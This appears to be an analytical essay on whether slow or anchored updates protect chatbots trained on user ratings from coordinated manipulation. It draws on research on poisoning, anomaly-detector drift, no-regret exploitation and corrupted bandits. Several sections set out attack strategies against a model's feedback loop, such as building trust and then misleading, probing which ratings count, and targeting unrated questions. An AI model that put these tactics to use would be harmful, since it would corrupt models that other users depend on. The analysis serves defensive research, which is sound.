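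Work on image generators suggests a compromise. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), a reference model that followed the trained model began to lose its ability to produce good images and then no longer restrained the trained model. The remedy was to let the reference model move only a limited distance from the original. Applied to a chatbot, this would let the company follow honest changes for a while but keep changes from accumulating indefinitely. The limit must not be too tight, though. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also uses a penalty tied to the original model to prevent drift, and warns that a strong penalty slows learning and can pull the model back towards poor output.

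Restarting every round from the original model, which was the robust option in an experiment by Wolf and colleagues, also keeps the permitted distance from adding up over rounds. Starting from a blend of the old and new models did better with a larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect it might catch up after more rounds. But restarting doesn't remove misleading ratings from the stored data, so the group's ratings push the model again at each retraining.

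### A pull back to the baseline in every round

One recent model contains both a step size and a kind of anchor, which makes it possible to see how they interact. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, study what happens when Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots and each chatbot learns from its own users. They place a chatbot at a political position z and update it by

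z(t+1) = z(t) + η(f(t) − z(t)) − λz(t)

where f is the average feedback from its users and λ is the strength of a pull towards a neutral baseline at zero. Without the last term this is the rule for θ. With it, the chatbot comes to rest where the two forces balance, at

z = f × η/(η + λ)

The step size η affects where the chatbot ends up if a separate pull, of strength λ, draws it back in every round. With the values in the main simulation, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the chatbot moves 83% of the way to its users' average. Raising λ to 0.05 reduces this to 50%, but with that same λ and η = 0.5, it would move 91% of the way. A small step therefore limits a sustained push if the pull does not weaken as the step shrinks.

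The formula also applies to honest feedback. If the group's push would have moved the chatbot by 0.08, setting η and λ both to 0.05 reduces this to 0.04. But if honest users want a change of 0.3, they will get only 0.15, however long they wait. The pull replaces a delay with a permanent shortfall, and the group has the same influence relative to honest users as before.

#### The fine-tuning experiment

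To find realistic values of η, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of language models that started out identical. Each model learned by DPO from simulated ratings on 500 questions from American opinion surveys. In each pair, one model's simulated raters were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's were 10% Democrats and 90% Republicans. The researchers then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties differ strongly.

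On average over five runs, the two copies chose different answers to 41% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy trained by Democrats gave more Democratic answers on average. The Qwen copies also disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions in subjects excluded from training, depending on the wording of the prompt. The single number θ can't represent such spillovers, and a group could use them by rating uncontroversial questions to influence the answers to disputed ones.

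The experiment also tested gentler training, with a third of the learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two. Under these settings, the Qwen copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on only 3.8%. This is more direct evidence than most that gentler training reduces the influence of a skewed group of raters, although the raters were honest and the experiment ran for only one round.

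Törnberg and colleagues convert how far the models' answers moved politically into step sizes of 0.017 to 0.019 for the gentle training and 0.038 to 0.070 for the stronger training. About six times as much training, counting both learning rate and number of passes, therefore made the models only two to four times as responsive. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment with planted examples.

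The slow setting in the table of shifts, 0.05, lies within the range for the stronger training. A model with η = 0.018 would take about 38 rounds to cover half the distance to its target. Törnberg and colleagues warn that their values aren't rates over time, since one step in their simulation does not correspond to one release. They also measured these values under a deliberately extreme contrast between groups of raters.

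A smaller test, with one run per condition on a model of 0.5 billion parameters, bears on the assumption that a group's effect is proportional to its share. The researchers replaced an increasing share of the ratings from each copy's own users with ratings from the general population. Disagreement between the copies was 31.9% with no replacement, 21.3% with a quarter replaced, 16.9% with half, 10.0% with three quarters and 3.8% with full replacement. A straight line between the endpoints would give 24.9%, 17.9% and 10.8% for the three intermediate shares, so proportionality is a fair description here. This fits the earlier suggestion that the share matters when honest people rate the same questions.

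In the same test, disagreement between the copies rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9% as the number of simulated users per question rose from 10 to 20 to 50. This suggests that more ratings of the same kind push the copies further apart, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because chance alone can produce a difference nearly as large as each of these increases. The condition with 20 users and no replacement occurs in both series, with different random seeds, and gave 26.9% in one and 31.9% in the other.

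#### When the share of the feedback changes

In the calculation with θ, the group's share of the feedback was constant, but Törnberg and colleagues let it vary. They simulated 5,000 users who chose among four chatbots by political fit. Each chatbot then moved towards its users, and the users chose again. Small initial differences between the chatbots grew when users cared enough about fit and the chatbots were responsive enough relative to the pull towards the baseline. When the chatbots were less responsive, users had to care more about fit before the differences grew. The differences stopped growing when every chatbot learned from all users' feedback.

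The simulation has no dishonest users, but it suggests how a group could exceed the limit of α(b − μ). If a shifted chatbot drives away people who dislike the new answers and attracts people who like them, the honest average moves towards the group's target. The group can then reduce its effort, because feedback from sincere users continues the shift. A slower update would help more here than in the simple calculation, since it keeps the shift small while users decide whether to leave. However, most users may not notice or care. In the human experiment that the simulation draws on, 71% of participants returned to a chatbot they had previously preferred.

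### Retraining on the outputs that users select

A company could train the next version directly on the outputs that users picked from the last one. This method has no anchor unless the company adds other data, so it resembles re-anchoring at every release. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) analyses this method when a competitor pays people to pick badly.

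In their model, each output x has a weight w(x) for honest users and a weight u(x) for the hired ones, and people pick outputs in proportion to these weights. If users choose from a very large number of outputs and the hired ones make up a share α, one round of retraining multiplies the probability of x by

(1 − α) × w(x)/average w + α × u(x)/average u

Wei and Zhang prove that the model keeps improving for honest users as long as w and u are positively correlated across its current outputs. Hired raters who mostly share the honest users' tastes do no lasting harm. If the correlation is negative, the guarantee no longer holds, and quality may fluctuate or decline.

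An example with two answers, worked out from their formula, shows how small a group can be and still have an effect. Suppose honest users prefer A to B by 1.5 to 1 and the group prefers B to A by 10 to 1. Without the group, B disappears. When B is rare, each round multiplies its probability by (1 − α)/1.5 + 10α, where α is the group's share of users. This is greater than 1 if α exceeds 3.6%. With α = 10%, B settles at 20% of answers. That is twice the group's share of users, because its members choose more consistently than the honest users, who are nearly indifferent.

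A smaller step doesn't change this outcome. Suppose the company blends each retrained version with the previous one, giving the new version a weight of η. If retraining alone would multiply the probability of B by m, the blend multiplies it by 1 + η(m − 1). This is greater than 1 whenever m is, so the blended model has the same threshold of 3.6% and the same resting point of 20%, though it takes longer to get there.

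Wei and Zhang tested attacks on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The simulated users liked aeroplanes best and ranked the other classes in a fixed order. In each round, the model produced 50,000 images and learned from the 25,000 that a reward model selected. An attacker reversed 20% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. When the attacker chose which comparisons to reverse with an optimisation method, the average reward for honest users fell round after round and the model came to produce mostly the classes they liked least, though image quality barely declined. When the attacker reversed comparisons at random, the reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated.

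A reward model can behave like this because it generalises from a few well-chosen comparisons to outputs that nobody rated. With a simple average of ratings, a fifth of the raters can move the result at most a fifth of the way to their target. The limit of α(b − μ) may therefore be too optimistic for real systems. However, the attacker in this experiment was strong, because they had a good estimate of what honest users want and could choose which fifth of the comparisons to reverse. In the lay summary of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang describe such manipulations as small, but a fifth of all comparisons would be a lot for a group of ordinary accounts.

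#### Mixing in reference data

Companies can add a fixed set of real data to every round. Wei and Zhang found that this pulled the mixture of classes back towards that of the real data, but not towards what honest users preferred. They conclude that a limited amount of real data doesn't defend against the attack. A more charitable reading is that the data worked as an anchor, limiting how far the model moved in every direction, including the one that users wanted.

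People may also come to like what the model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which users' preferences move a little towards the model's output after each round. If the company trains only on selected outputs, an item with a large enough initial advantage takes over completely, and users come to prefer it. Many final states are possible, and the starting point determines which one results.

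The effect also appeared in another image generator on CIFAR-10. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, most images became cats. With 90% reference data in every round, each class stayed near 10% in both cases.

These runs had no manipulator, but they cast doubt on the result that the effect of a burst fades. The effect fades because honest users still want what they wanted before. If the burst changes what those users see and they grow used to it, the group may be able to stop after giving its item an early lead. A slow model would then have a real advantage, since a short burst might never create a large enough lead.

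Wei, Xie and colleagues also prove that with enough reference data, the system reaches the same final state from any starting point, so a temporary push would have no permanent effect. But even when users are almost indifferent between outputs, their theorem guarantees this only if more than five sixths of the training data are reference data. With the strong preferences used in the experiment, the user-selected share would have to be below one part in ten billion. The researchers note that their bounds describe the worst case. The runs with 90% reference data behaved well, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

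Using so much reference data also made the model less responsive to its users. In those runs, simulated users who preferred aeroplanes got hardly more of them than users who preferred cats did. As a less drastic solution, Wei, Xie and colleagues chose the content of the reference data more carefully. They wanted each of four rare classes to keep at least 8% of the output, and assigned a higher collection cost to images of those classes. Evenly mixed reference data missed the target even when it made up half of each round, leaving the four classes at 6% to 8%. A selection weighted towards the rare classes met the target with only a third of each round, but cost about 7% more than the even mixture. A company that knows which answers a group is likely to attack could protect those answers in the same way and let users influence the rest of the model more.

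## Can patient users defeat a slow learner?

A group that knows how a slow learner updates can usually still move it, either by pushing for longer or by choosing when to push. The group's share of the feedback or its budget often limits how far it gets, but the slow updating rarely does. The evidence comes from theory and from systems much simpler than language models, so how well it applies depends largely on whether each result's assumptions fit a crowd of raters.

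### Gradual poisoning

Security researchers encountered this problem in programs that monitor a computer network for unusual traffic. Such a detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic deviates too far from that. Because normal traffic changes, the detector has to keep retraining on recent data, and an attacker can supply some of that data.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied attacks on a detector that uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation in network traffic. The attacker sends useless traffic along the route they want to use later, so the detector learns to treat heavy variation there as normal. In the group's earlier experiments, the detector missed 4% of attacks after training on clean data and 24% after the attacker had increased traffic on the chosen links by an average of 10%. A slower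 attack, which raised the volume only 5% from one week to the next, did better, with a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks. The researchers call this a boiling-frog attack. It works because the detector compares each week's traffic with a standard that the previous weeks have already shifted.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calculates how fast this kind of attack can proceed against a very simple detector. The detector accepts a new point only if it lies within a fixed radius of the centroid, which is the average of the points accepted so far. An attacker who wants it to accept a target point outside that radius must drag the centroid towards the target. The best move each time is to submit a point exactly one radius from the current centroid, towards the target, since the detector would reject anything further out.

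Suppose first that the attacker supplies all the new data. The detector starts with n honest points, and D is the distance the centroid has moved after i attack points, measured in radii. If the memory has a fixed length, so that the average always covers n points, then

D = i/n

If the detector remembers everything, then

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

| Distance moved, in radii | Attack points needed, fixed memory of 1,000 | Attack points needed, growing memory that starts at 1,000 |
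|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | at least 649 |
| 1 | 1,000 | at least 1,718 |
| 3 | 3,000 | at least 19,086 |
| 5 | 5,000 | at least 147,413 |

The growth rates differ because the two kinds of memory give each new point a different weight. With a fixed memory, every attack point has a weight of 1/n, so the thousandth moves the centroid as far as the first did. With a growing memory, the weights shrink roughly as 1/(n + 1), 1/(n + 2) and so on, and their sum grows only logarithmically. But honest new data loses weight at the same rate, and the detector learns continuously to keep up with change. Kloft and Laskov therefore don't regard the growing memory as a practical solution.

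The way a detector with a fixed memory makes room for new points hardly matters. One option is to subtract the current average, which is the same as the update rule for θ with a step size of 1/n. Deleting the oldest point or a random one gives the attacker about the same rate of progress. Deleting the stored point most similar to the new one keeps the memory varied, but in simulations the attack still advanced steadily, and with high-dimensional data it advanced faster than against the simple average. In a preprint of the same work, Kloft and Laskov (2010) also found steady progress in tests with recorded web traffic and 20 kinds of real attack.

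#### When honest data arrives as well

The outlook improves if the attacker supplies only a share α of the new data. For a fixed memory, Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected distance after i new points of either kind is

(α/(1 − α)) × (1 − (1 − (1 − α)/n)^i)

The second factor approaches 1, so the centroid on average never moves further than α/(1 − α) radii. That is 0.05 radii for a share of 5%, 0.25 for 20% and one full radius for 50%. A target that lies further than this outside the accepted zone is out of reach, however long the attacker continues. (The published article prints the inequality for this condition the wrong way round.)

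The memory length n affects how long the attacker needs but not the limit, just as the step size did for a chatbot, where the limit was α(b − μ). In the chatbot case the group always reported the same value b, whereas this attacker stays one radius ahead of a moving centroid. Adapting in this way raises the limit from α radii to α/(1 − α) radii, which makes little difference for a small group. At a share of 10%, the limit rises from 0.10 to 0.11 radii.

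As with the chatbot, a growing memory slows the attacker but doesn't change the limit. By the same equations, an attacker with a 5% share gets 90% of the way to that limit after about 2.4n new points with a fixed memory and about 10n with a growing one.

This result has a weak point, which is that the detector also rejects honest data. As the centroid moves, some honest points on the far side fall outside the radius, and the detector discards them. The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises, and the centroid moves faster. To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov have the operator restore an earlier, safe version once the detector rejects more than a fraction f of honest points. The limit then becomes

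(α + f(1 − α)) / ((1 − α)(1 − f))

With α = 5% and f = 1%, it is 0.063 instead of 0.053. A company that discards ratings because they disagree with its current model runs the same risk of silencing honest users. It would also struggle to apply the remedy, because it can't tell which of the rejected ratings were honest.

The theory assumes a single attacker who knows the rule and the current state of the system. This fits a crowd of raters reasonably well, because a well-organised group can act as one attacker and observe the chatbot by using it. However, the group can't place its feedback as precisely as the attacker in the theory, because it can only rate answers that the model writes. The theory's detector is also a plain average, and the experiment by Wei and Zhang suggests that a group might exceed such a limit when a reward model generalises from its ratings. On a question that nobody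 outside the group rates, α is 1 and the ceiling disappears.

### Who moves first?

In game theory, a Stackelberg game has a leader, who makes a move they can't take back, and a follower, who sees that move and chooses the best reply. A leader who plans ahead picks the move that will work out best for them once the follower has replied.

Earlier studies of people who adapt to a decision rule, such as loan applicants who try to improve their credit score, assumed that the institution leads. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that who leads depends on which side adapts faster. In their model, the faster side updates so many times between the slower side's moves that it practically settles on its best reply. The slower side therefore has to plan for that reply, which makes it the leader.

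They illustrate this with a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to study it and write messages that get past it. If the company retrains it every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, studying today's filter is of little use. The spammers have to anticipate how the filter will react to their next batch, which makes them the leaders.

A company with a slow update rule is thus a leader, and its users have time to work out the best response. A coordinated group could search at length for prompts on which the model sometimes gives a good answer and sometimes the one the group wants to plant, then rate answers to only those prompts. A company that updated faster would make some of that preparation obsolete, but its frequent releases would also help the group build on earlier gains.

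Zrnic and colleagues also show that both sides can be better off when the platform is faster. Their main case is logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Everyone wants a high score, and people can put effort into changing the features that the platform sees, but they can't change the true outcome. Both sides then prefer the result in which the people lead, probably because a fast platform adjusts to any general inflation of the features, so inflating them isn't worth the effort. With a slow platform, people do put in that effort, and the platform has to allow for the inflation in advance.

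This doesn't carry over directly to ratings, because the platform in the logistic example still learns the true outcomes, whereas a group of dishonest raters falsifies the labels that the company learns from. A company that updates quickly would follow the false labels sooner. The same paper describes ride-hailing drivers who log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage, then return when fares have risen. The trick is profitable because the algorithm reacts quickly. In general, either side may prefer to lead or to follow, depending on what each wants.

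Zrnic and colleagues model users by their combined behaviour, so their theory applies to a population as well as to a single opponent. But it assumes that all the users share one aim, while a chatbot's raters include honest people and manipulators who want opposite things. The platform must also know how fast its users adapt, which a group can hide by waiting.

### How patient does the group have to be?

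*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a user who knows how a platform learns and behaves so as to get better recommendations later. For example, someone may avoid clicking on an interesting post because they don't want to see many more like it. Cen and her co-authors conclude that waiting before using new data is unlikely to stop such behaviour, although it would work on users who care mainly about the near future.

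That conclusion follows from how they set up the model. Their user cares only about where the platform ends up and not about when it gets there, so a delay can't matter. Whether real manipulators are so patient is an empirical question. The calculation with θ can at least show how much patience they need. Suppose a gain in the next round is worth only δ times as much to the group as the same gain now. One round of misleading ratings, including its fading effect in later rounds, is then worth

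ηα(b − μ) / (1 − δ(1 − η))

With the earlier values, where α(b − μ) is 0.08, this gives:

| Value of a gain one round later (δ) | Worth of one misleading round at η = 0.5 | Worth of one misleading round at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.99 | 0.079 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.073 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.008 |

When the company slows down, a fully patient group loses none of the value of its manipulation, a group with δ = 0.99 loses about 15%, and a group with δ = 0.5 loses about 86%. If misleading ratings take effort, a loss of about 86% could be enough to make the group give up.

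People discount by calendar time rather than by release, so the release interval matters here too. A discount of 1% per round halves the value of a gain after 69 rounds, which is about two weeks at Cursor's fastest pace and nearly 14 years at the pace of GPT-4o's major updates. A group trying to influence an election next month is impatient at almost any pace, because gains after the vote are worthless to it, while a manufacturer promoting its brand can wait for years.

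Cen and colleagues describe a single user with full knowledge of the algorithm who wants to improve what the platform shows them. A manipulator wants to change what other people see and may never use the answers. The basic incentive is similar, however, and Cen and colleagues cite a lab experiment in which more than half of the users deliberately tried to influence what they were shown. They also warn against switching to signals that users haven't yet learned to manipulate, such as how long they look at a post, because users start to manipulate those too once they find out.

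### Building up a history and then turning on it

So far the group has always pushed in one direction. Against a learner that relies on a long record, it can sometimes do better by behaving well first. Consider an invented game in which a company decides each round how much weight to give a group's ratings, without knowing whether the group is being honest that round. Afterwards the company learns whether the group was honest, and can work out what result each possible weight would have produced.

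| Company's choice | Company's result if the ratings are honest | Company's result if they are misleading | Group's gain from misleading ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | +3 | −3 | 2 |
| Half weight | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| No weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Honest ratings bring the group nothing. The company always chooses the option with the highest total so far, counting all past rounds equally.

If the group misleads at random in a fixed fraction of the rounds, it can gain at most 2/3 per round. It gains this much by misleading in either a third of the rounds, the highest fraction at which the company still gives its feedback full weight, or two thirds, the highest at which the company still gives it half weight.

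Suppose the group is honest for 100 rounds and then misleads for 200. After the honest phase, full weight has a total of 300 and half weight a total of 200. Each round of misleading ratings reduces the full-weight total by 3 and the half-weight total by 1, so the company keeps giving full weight for another 50 rounds. It then gives half weight for 150 rounds, until the half-weight total reaches zero. The group gains 50 × 2 + 150 × 1 = 250 over 300 rounds, or 0.83 per round, which is a quarter more than it could gain with any fixed fraction.

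Regret, the usual measure of a learner's performance, misses this problem. It is the difference between what the best single option would have earned over the whole period and what the learner earned. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero in the long run. In this game the company earns 300 in the honest phase and loses 150 at full weight and 150 at half weight, for a total of zero. Permanent half weight or no weight would also have earned zero, and permanent full weight would have lost 300. The company therefore has no regret, even though it trusted a group that was deceiving it for 200 rounds in a row.

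A stricter measure, swap regret, does capture it. It compares each option the learner chose with the alternatives, over only the rounds in which the learner chose that option. Whenever the company chose half weight, the group was misleading it, and zero weight would have saved 150. According to Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, research on exploiting no-regret learners began with Braverman and colleagues in 2018, and showed that some ordinary no-regret algorithms can be manipulated. Against algorithms with no swap regret, an opponent gains no more than by openly committing to a strategy in advance. Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that when one side's gain isn't necessarily the other's loss, an opponent's additional gain can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

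The group can save up more credit when the company gives old rounds more weight. If all rounds count equally, 1,000 honest rounds allow 2,000 misleading ones before the company stops listening. If old rounds fade with a step size of 0.05, even the longest honest history allows only about 22. The difference matters most when the group can choose when to mislead, for example by being helpful on unimportant questions for a year and then misleading the company in the weeks before an election.

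A very short memory doesn't work either. If the company looks only at the previous round, and gives full weight after an honest round and none after a misleading one, the group can alternate between the two. It then gains 2 in every second round, or 1 per round on average, which is more than it gained from the long memory. The company loses 3 in every two rounds, while permanent half weight would have earned it 1. Both rules fail because the group can predict exactly what the company will do next.

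The game favours the company by assuming that it learns after every round whether the ratings were honest. Companies that train on ratings often never find out, in which case a group doesn't need to build up a history of honest ratings. The game fits best where a company keeps a reputation score for each account or source, since an account can build a reputation and later exploit it.

#### Smaller reactions to the record

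Some no-regret algorithms also have a learning rate, which determines how strongly they react to the total record. It differs from the step size because a low rate doesn't make old rounds fade. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) analyses what an opponent can gain from such a learner when one side's gain is always the other's loss. The paper compares this to a penalty kick against a goalkeeper who leans towards the side favoured by his record of past kicks. The kicker knows this and can use some kicks to influence where the goalkeeper dives next.

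In this setting, no-regret learning rules out gains that grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, but the opponent can still make smaller gains. Under suitable conditions, with a constant learning rate g, it can gain an amount of order g × T by exploiting the learner's movements, or of order 1/g by exploiting the learner's delay in moving away from a poor response. Lowering the rate reduces the first gain but increases the second, so it helps only up to a point. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, a rate of 0.1 gives gains of 1,000 and 10 respectively, a rate of 0.01 gives 100 for each, and a rate of 0.001 gives 10 and 1,000.

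Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's new result is that random noise in the payoffs a learner sees often doesn't protect it. The scatter of honest ratings may therefore not make a company harder to steer, even if it stops manipulators from predicting the company's exact state. With a commonly used schedule of falling learning rates and noise that averages zero, the opponent's gain is of order √T, as it is without noise, provided that the opponent can profit from the learner's average response.

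The opponent in the game knows the payoffs and the update rule, and is the only other player. A manipulator may know roughly how a company trains its model, but doesn't know the payoffs precisely. The game also assumes strictly opposed interests, but a group promoting a brand doesn't gain exactly what the company loses.

#### Probing for a secret

Learning can also reveal the learner's private information. Okumura gives the example of an advertiser who uses a standard learning algorithm to bid in auctions and privately values an advert at one of two amounts. The auctioneer first sets a minimum price halfway between them. The algorithm soon learns to bid if the advertiser's value is high and to hold back if it is low, which reveals the value to the auctioneer. The auctioneer then sets the minimum price just below that value and keeps almost all the profit from then on. Okumura proves that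 when the private value stays the same, every no-regret algorithm is vulnerable to this, including those that resist the manipulation described above.

A group of raters could use a similar two-stage plan against a secret filter. They would submit various kinds of ratings, see which kinds appear to affect the next release, and then submit only those. This is an analogy, not a consequence of the theorem, because raters don't set prices and can't clearly see the effect of their ratings. More frequent releases would give them more chances to observe that effect.

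Okumura's defence checks whether the other side's behaviour is stable. The algorithm begins with a short exploration phase that doesn't depend on the private value. It then learns normally but compares later outcomes with those of the first phase, and if they differ in a suspicious way, it permanently stops trading. A company could similarly stop training on public ratings. But honest users also change their minds, and a stability test would often mistake this for manipulation and shut them out permanently, which would be a serious loss.

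### When inertia itself causes regret

In an appendix to *Distributed Constraint Optimization via Online Learning and Iterative Pricing*, Zilberstein, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2026) prove that one form of inertia can destroy the no-regret property. The paper is about how satellites can divide observation tasks among themselves. It uses "inertia" in a narrower sense than here, to mean that, with probability p, the learner ignores its algorithm and repeats its previous action.

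The proof uses a learner with two actions and an environment that reacts to it. In every round, the action the learner took last time costs 1 and the other earns 1. Suppose the algorithm would always switch to the other action. Without inertia, the learner would earn 1 in every round. With inertia it earns 1 with probability 1 − p and loses 1 with probability p, which gives an average of 1 − 2p. The payoffs of the two actions always add up to zero, so the better of them, taken throughout, would have earned at least zero. Over T rounds, the expected regret is therefore at least

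(2p − 1)(T − 1)

If the learner repeats itself 90% of the time, the regret is at least 800 after 1,001 rounds, and it keeps growing at the same rate. If the learner repeats itself half the time or less, the formula gives no useful bound.

The counterexample shows that a learner with a strong added tendency to repeat itself can't keep a guarantee that holds against every possible opponent. It gives little evidence about how badly a deployed chatbot would do, because the opponent has complete control of the payoffs and reverses them after each move. A group of raters may be able to reverse its own ratings, but it can't change which answer is good for other users, and honest raters wouldn't follow its reversals. The group would come closest to the opponent's power on a question that nobody else rates.

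A small step size also resembles damping, another technique in the same paper. Damping mixes the learner's previous probabilities with the new ones, just as the step size mixes the model's previous state with its new one. Zilberstein and colleagues offer no such proof for damping. In their experiments on colouring networks, a standard test problem, one of the no-regret algorithms worked best with neither damping nor inertia. But all the participants in those experiments were trying to solve the same problem, so the results are not evidence about manipulation.

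### A group with a limited budget

Most of these results let the manipulator continue indefinitely at no cost. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, consider what happens when manipulation is expensive. A leader repeatedly sets incentives for one follower and has to estimate the follower's private preference from noisy observations of what the follower does. The follower knows how the leader learns. In each round, apart from a constant, the follower pays

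D × m² + q × (z − z*)²

Here m is how far the follower departs from the action that would be best in that round alone, z is the leader's estimate, and z* is the estimate the follower wants the leader to have. D and q are positive constants. Manipulation reduces the follower's reward now and may increase it later by moving z towards z*.

The follower has a budget C for the expected sum of D × m² over all T rounds. Güçlü and colleagues prove that the leader's regret, measured against a leader who knows the preference, grows at the rate of

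max{log T, min{C, T}}

This is the best rate any learning policy can achieve. The log T part remains even without manipulation, because the leader needs time to average out the noise. The squared error of an average falls roughly as 1/t, and these errors add up to about log T. Once the manipulation budget exceeds this level, regret grows in proportion to the budget, up to a maximum proportional to T.

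A simple example suggests why the budget enters directly. If the follower spreads it evenly over T rounds, each departure has a size of about √(C/T), again ignoring constants. This biases the leader's average by a similar amount, which causes a squared error of C/T in every round and C in total. Because the budget limits the sum of squared departures, a budget of 1 allows either one departure of size 1 or 100 of size 0.1, and the 100 small ones add up to ten times as much. This kind of limit therefore favours a patient attack over a burst.

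The result is reassuring if the group's total budget is fixed, because the group can then cause only a limited total loss beyond what the leader loses to noise anyway, and its effect per round shrinks towards zero. But if the group can sustain the same effort in every round, its budget is proportional to T and the loss per round never disappears.

More manipulation isn't always worse for the leader. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the leader's learning rule is biased and the follower's manipulation partly cancels the bias. A small manipulation budget then reduces the leader's regret, and only a larger one increases it. A company can't rely on this effect, because it requires a biased rule and a follower who happens to push against the bias.

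A coordinated group can play the role of the single follower, and assuming that it knows the learning rule is cautious. But the follower's preference never changes and nobody else provides feedback, whereas a company has to learn from honest users whose wishes drift while the group interferes. The squared cost is also doubtful for people who click buttons, because ten misleading ratings probably take about ten times as much work as one, whether the group submits them on one day or on ten. If so, spreading them out saves no effort, and the remaining reason to do it is to avoid notice. Volunteers who each rate a few answers a day have a budget that grows with time, so they belong to the case in which the loss continues for as long as they keep rating.

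## What does slow updating cost when the feedback is honest?

A slow update rule delays changes from sincere feedback as much as changes from dishonest feedback. When honest users' wishes drift at a steady rate v, a model with update rate η lags behind them by v/η. A cleverer rule can't avoid this delay unless the company knows something about the raters beyond their ratings.

### Two worlds with the same ratings

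The chatbot in the earlier example recommends a brand in 20% of its answers, which is what its users want, until the people behind a tenth of the feedback start asking for the brand in every answer. In a sincere world, these people have changed their minds, perhaps because the product has improved. In a paid world, the manufacturer has hired them, and they privately still think 20% is right. They rate the same answers in the same way at the same times in both worlds.

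If hired users submit the same ratings that sincere users would, an update rule based only on ratings produces the same chatbot in either case, so it can't follow the sincere users and ignore the hired ones. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help, because the probability of each outcome would also be the same in both cases.

If the company wants the chatbot to reflect the average of what people sincerely want, the right share is 28% in the sincere world and 20% in the paid one. Wherever the chatbot ends up, its errors in the two worlds add up to at least 8 percentage points, and the step size only affects how the error is divided between them. After five rounds at η = 0.05, the chatbot has moved 1.8 points, so it is off by 1.8 points in the paid world and 6.2 points in the sincere one. At η = 0.5, it is off by about 7.75 points in the paid world and 0.25 points in the sincere one.

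A company that can't tell which world it is in might want to hedge. If it gives the sincere world a probability of q, it minimises the expected squared error by moving the chatbot a fraction q of the way and then stopping. With q = 0.5, it would stop at 24%. A slow chatbot passes 24% in the fourteenth round and keeps going, so slow updating hedges only temporarily. A constant pull towards a baseline, as in the model by Törnberg and colleagues, could hold the chatbot at 24%, but it would also hold back every other sincere change.

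The argument assumes that sincere and hired raters behave alike over time. If hired groups usually give up after a few weeks and sincere changes last, a slow rule filters out more manipulation than sincere feedback. But a hired group can persist for longer, and some sincere changes are short or urgent. If a regulator recalled a medicine, ratings of answers that recommend it might turn negative overnight, much as they would in a burst attack by a competitor.

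Li (2021) studies a version of this problem in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, asking when a change in an average can be detected if an adversary controls a fixed share of the data. The adversary can fake a change or hide a real one, and the size of their share determines what anyone can detect. In the brand example, suppose honest users start to want the brand more often, and a group that supplies a tenth of the feedback responds by always asking for none. The honest users' preferred share can then rise from 20% to about 22% without changing the overall average.

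### What does robustness cost in theory?

The most precise results on how much robustness increases regret are for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Regret is again measured against always choosing the best option. If the average rewards never change, good algorithms keep regret very low, with each inferior option adding about (log T)/Δ over T rounds, where Δ is the gap between its average reward and the best option's.

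#### Corrupted rewards

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, let an adversary alter the rewards before the learner sees them. They define the total corruption, C, as the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any option's reward in each round. One of their examples is click fraud, in which bots trigger a company's advert and never click on it, so that a competitor's advert looks better. Standard algorithms handle such corruption badly because they rule out options after a few early observations. An adversary can make them permanently discard the best option by corrupting on the order of log T early rounds, where T is the total number of rounds.

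The remedy is to run several learners at different speeds. The fastest soon settles on an option but has no protection against corrupted feedback. Each slower learner acts in only a small, random share of the rounds, so it is exposed to only a small share of the corruption. When a slower learner rules out an option, the faster ones must drop it too. A chatbot using this approach would follow new feedback quickly but provisionally, and a slower process could overrule the result.

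The regret of this method is about K × C times the usual amount. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives an algorithm whose regret is the usual amount plus a corruption term of order K × C. With two options, a gap of 0.1 and C = 100, the corruption term falls from about 2,000 to about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zimmert and Seldin removed the factor K in 2021, according to a survey of bounds in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025).

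The algorithm by Gupta and his co-authors never discards an option permanently. It works in periods, each roughly four times as long as the last, and in every period it gives even the options that look bad a few tries. Each period relies only on estimates from the one before, so early corruption loses its influence.

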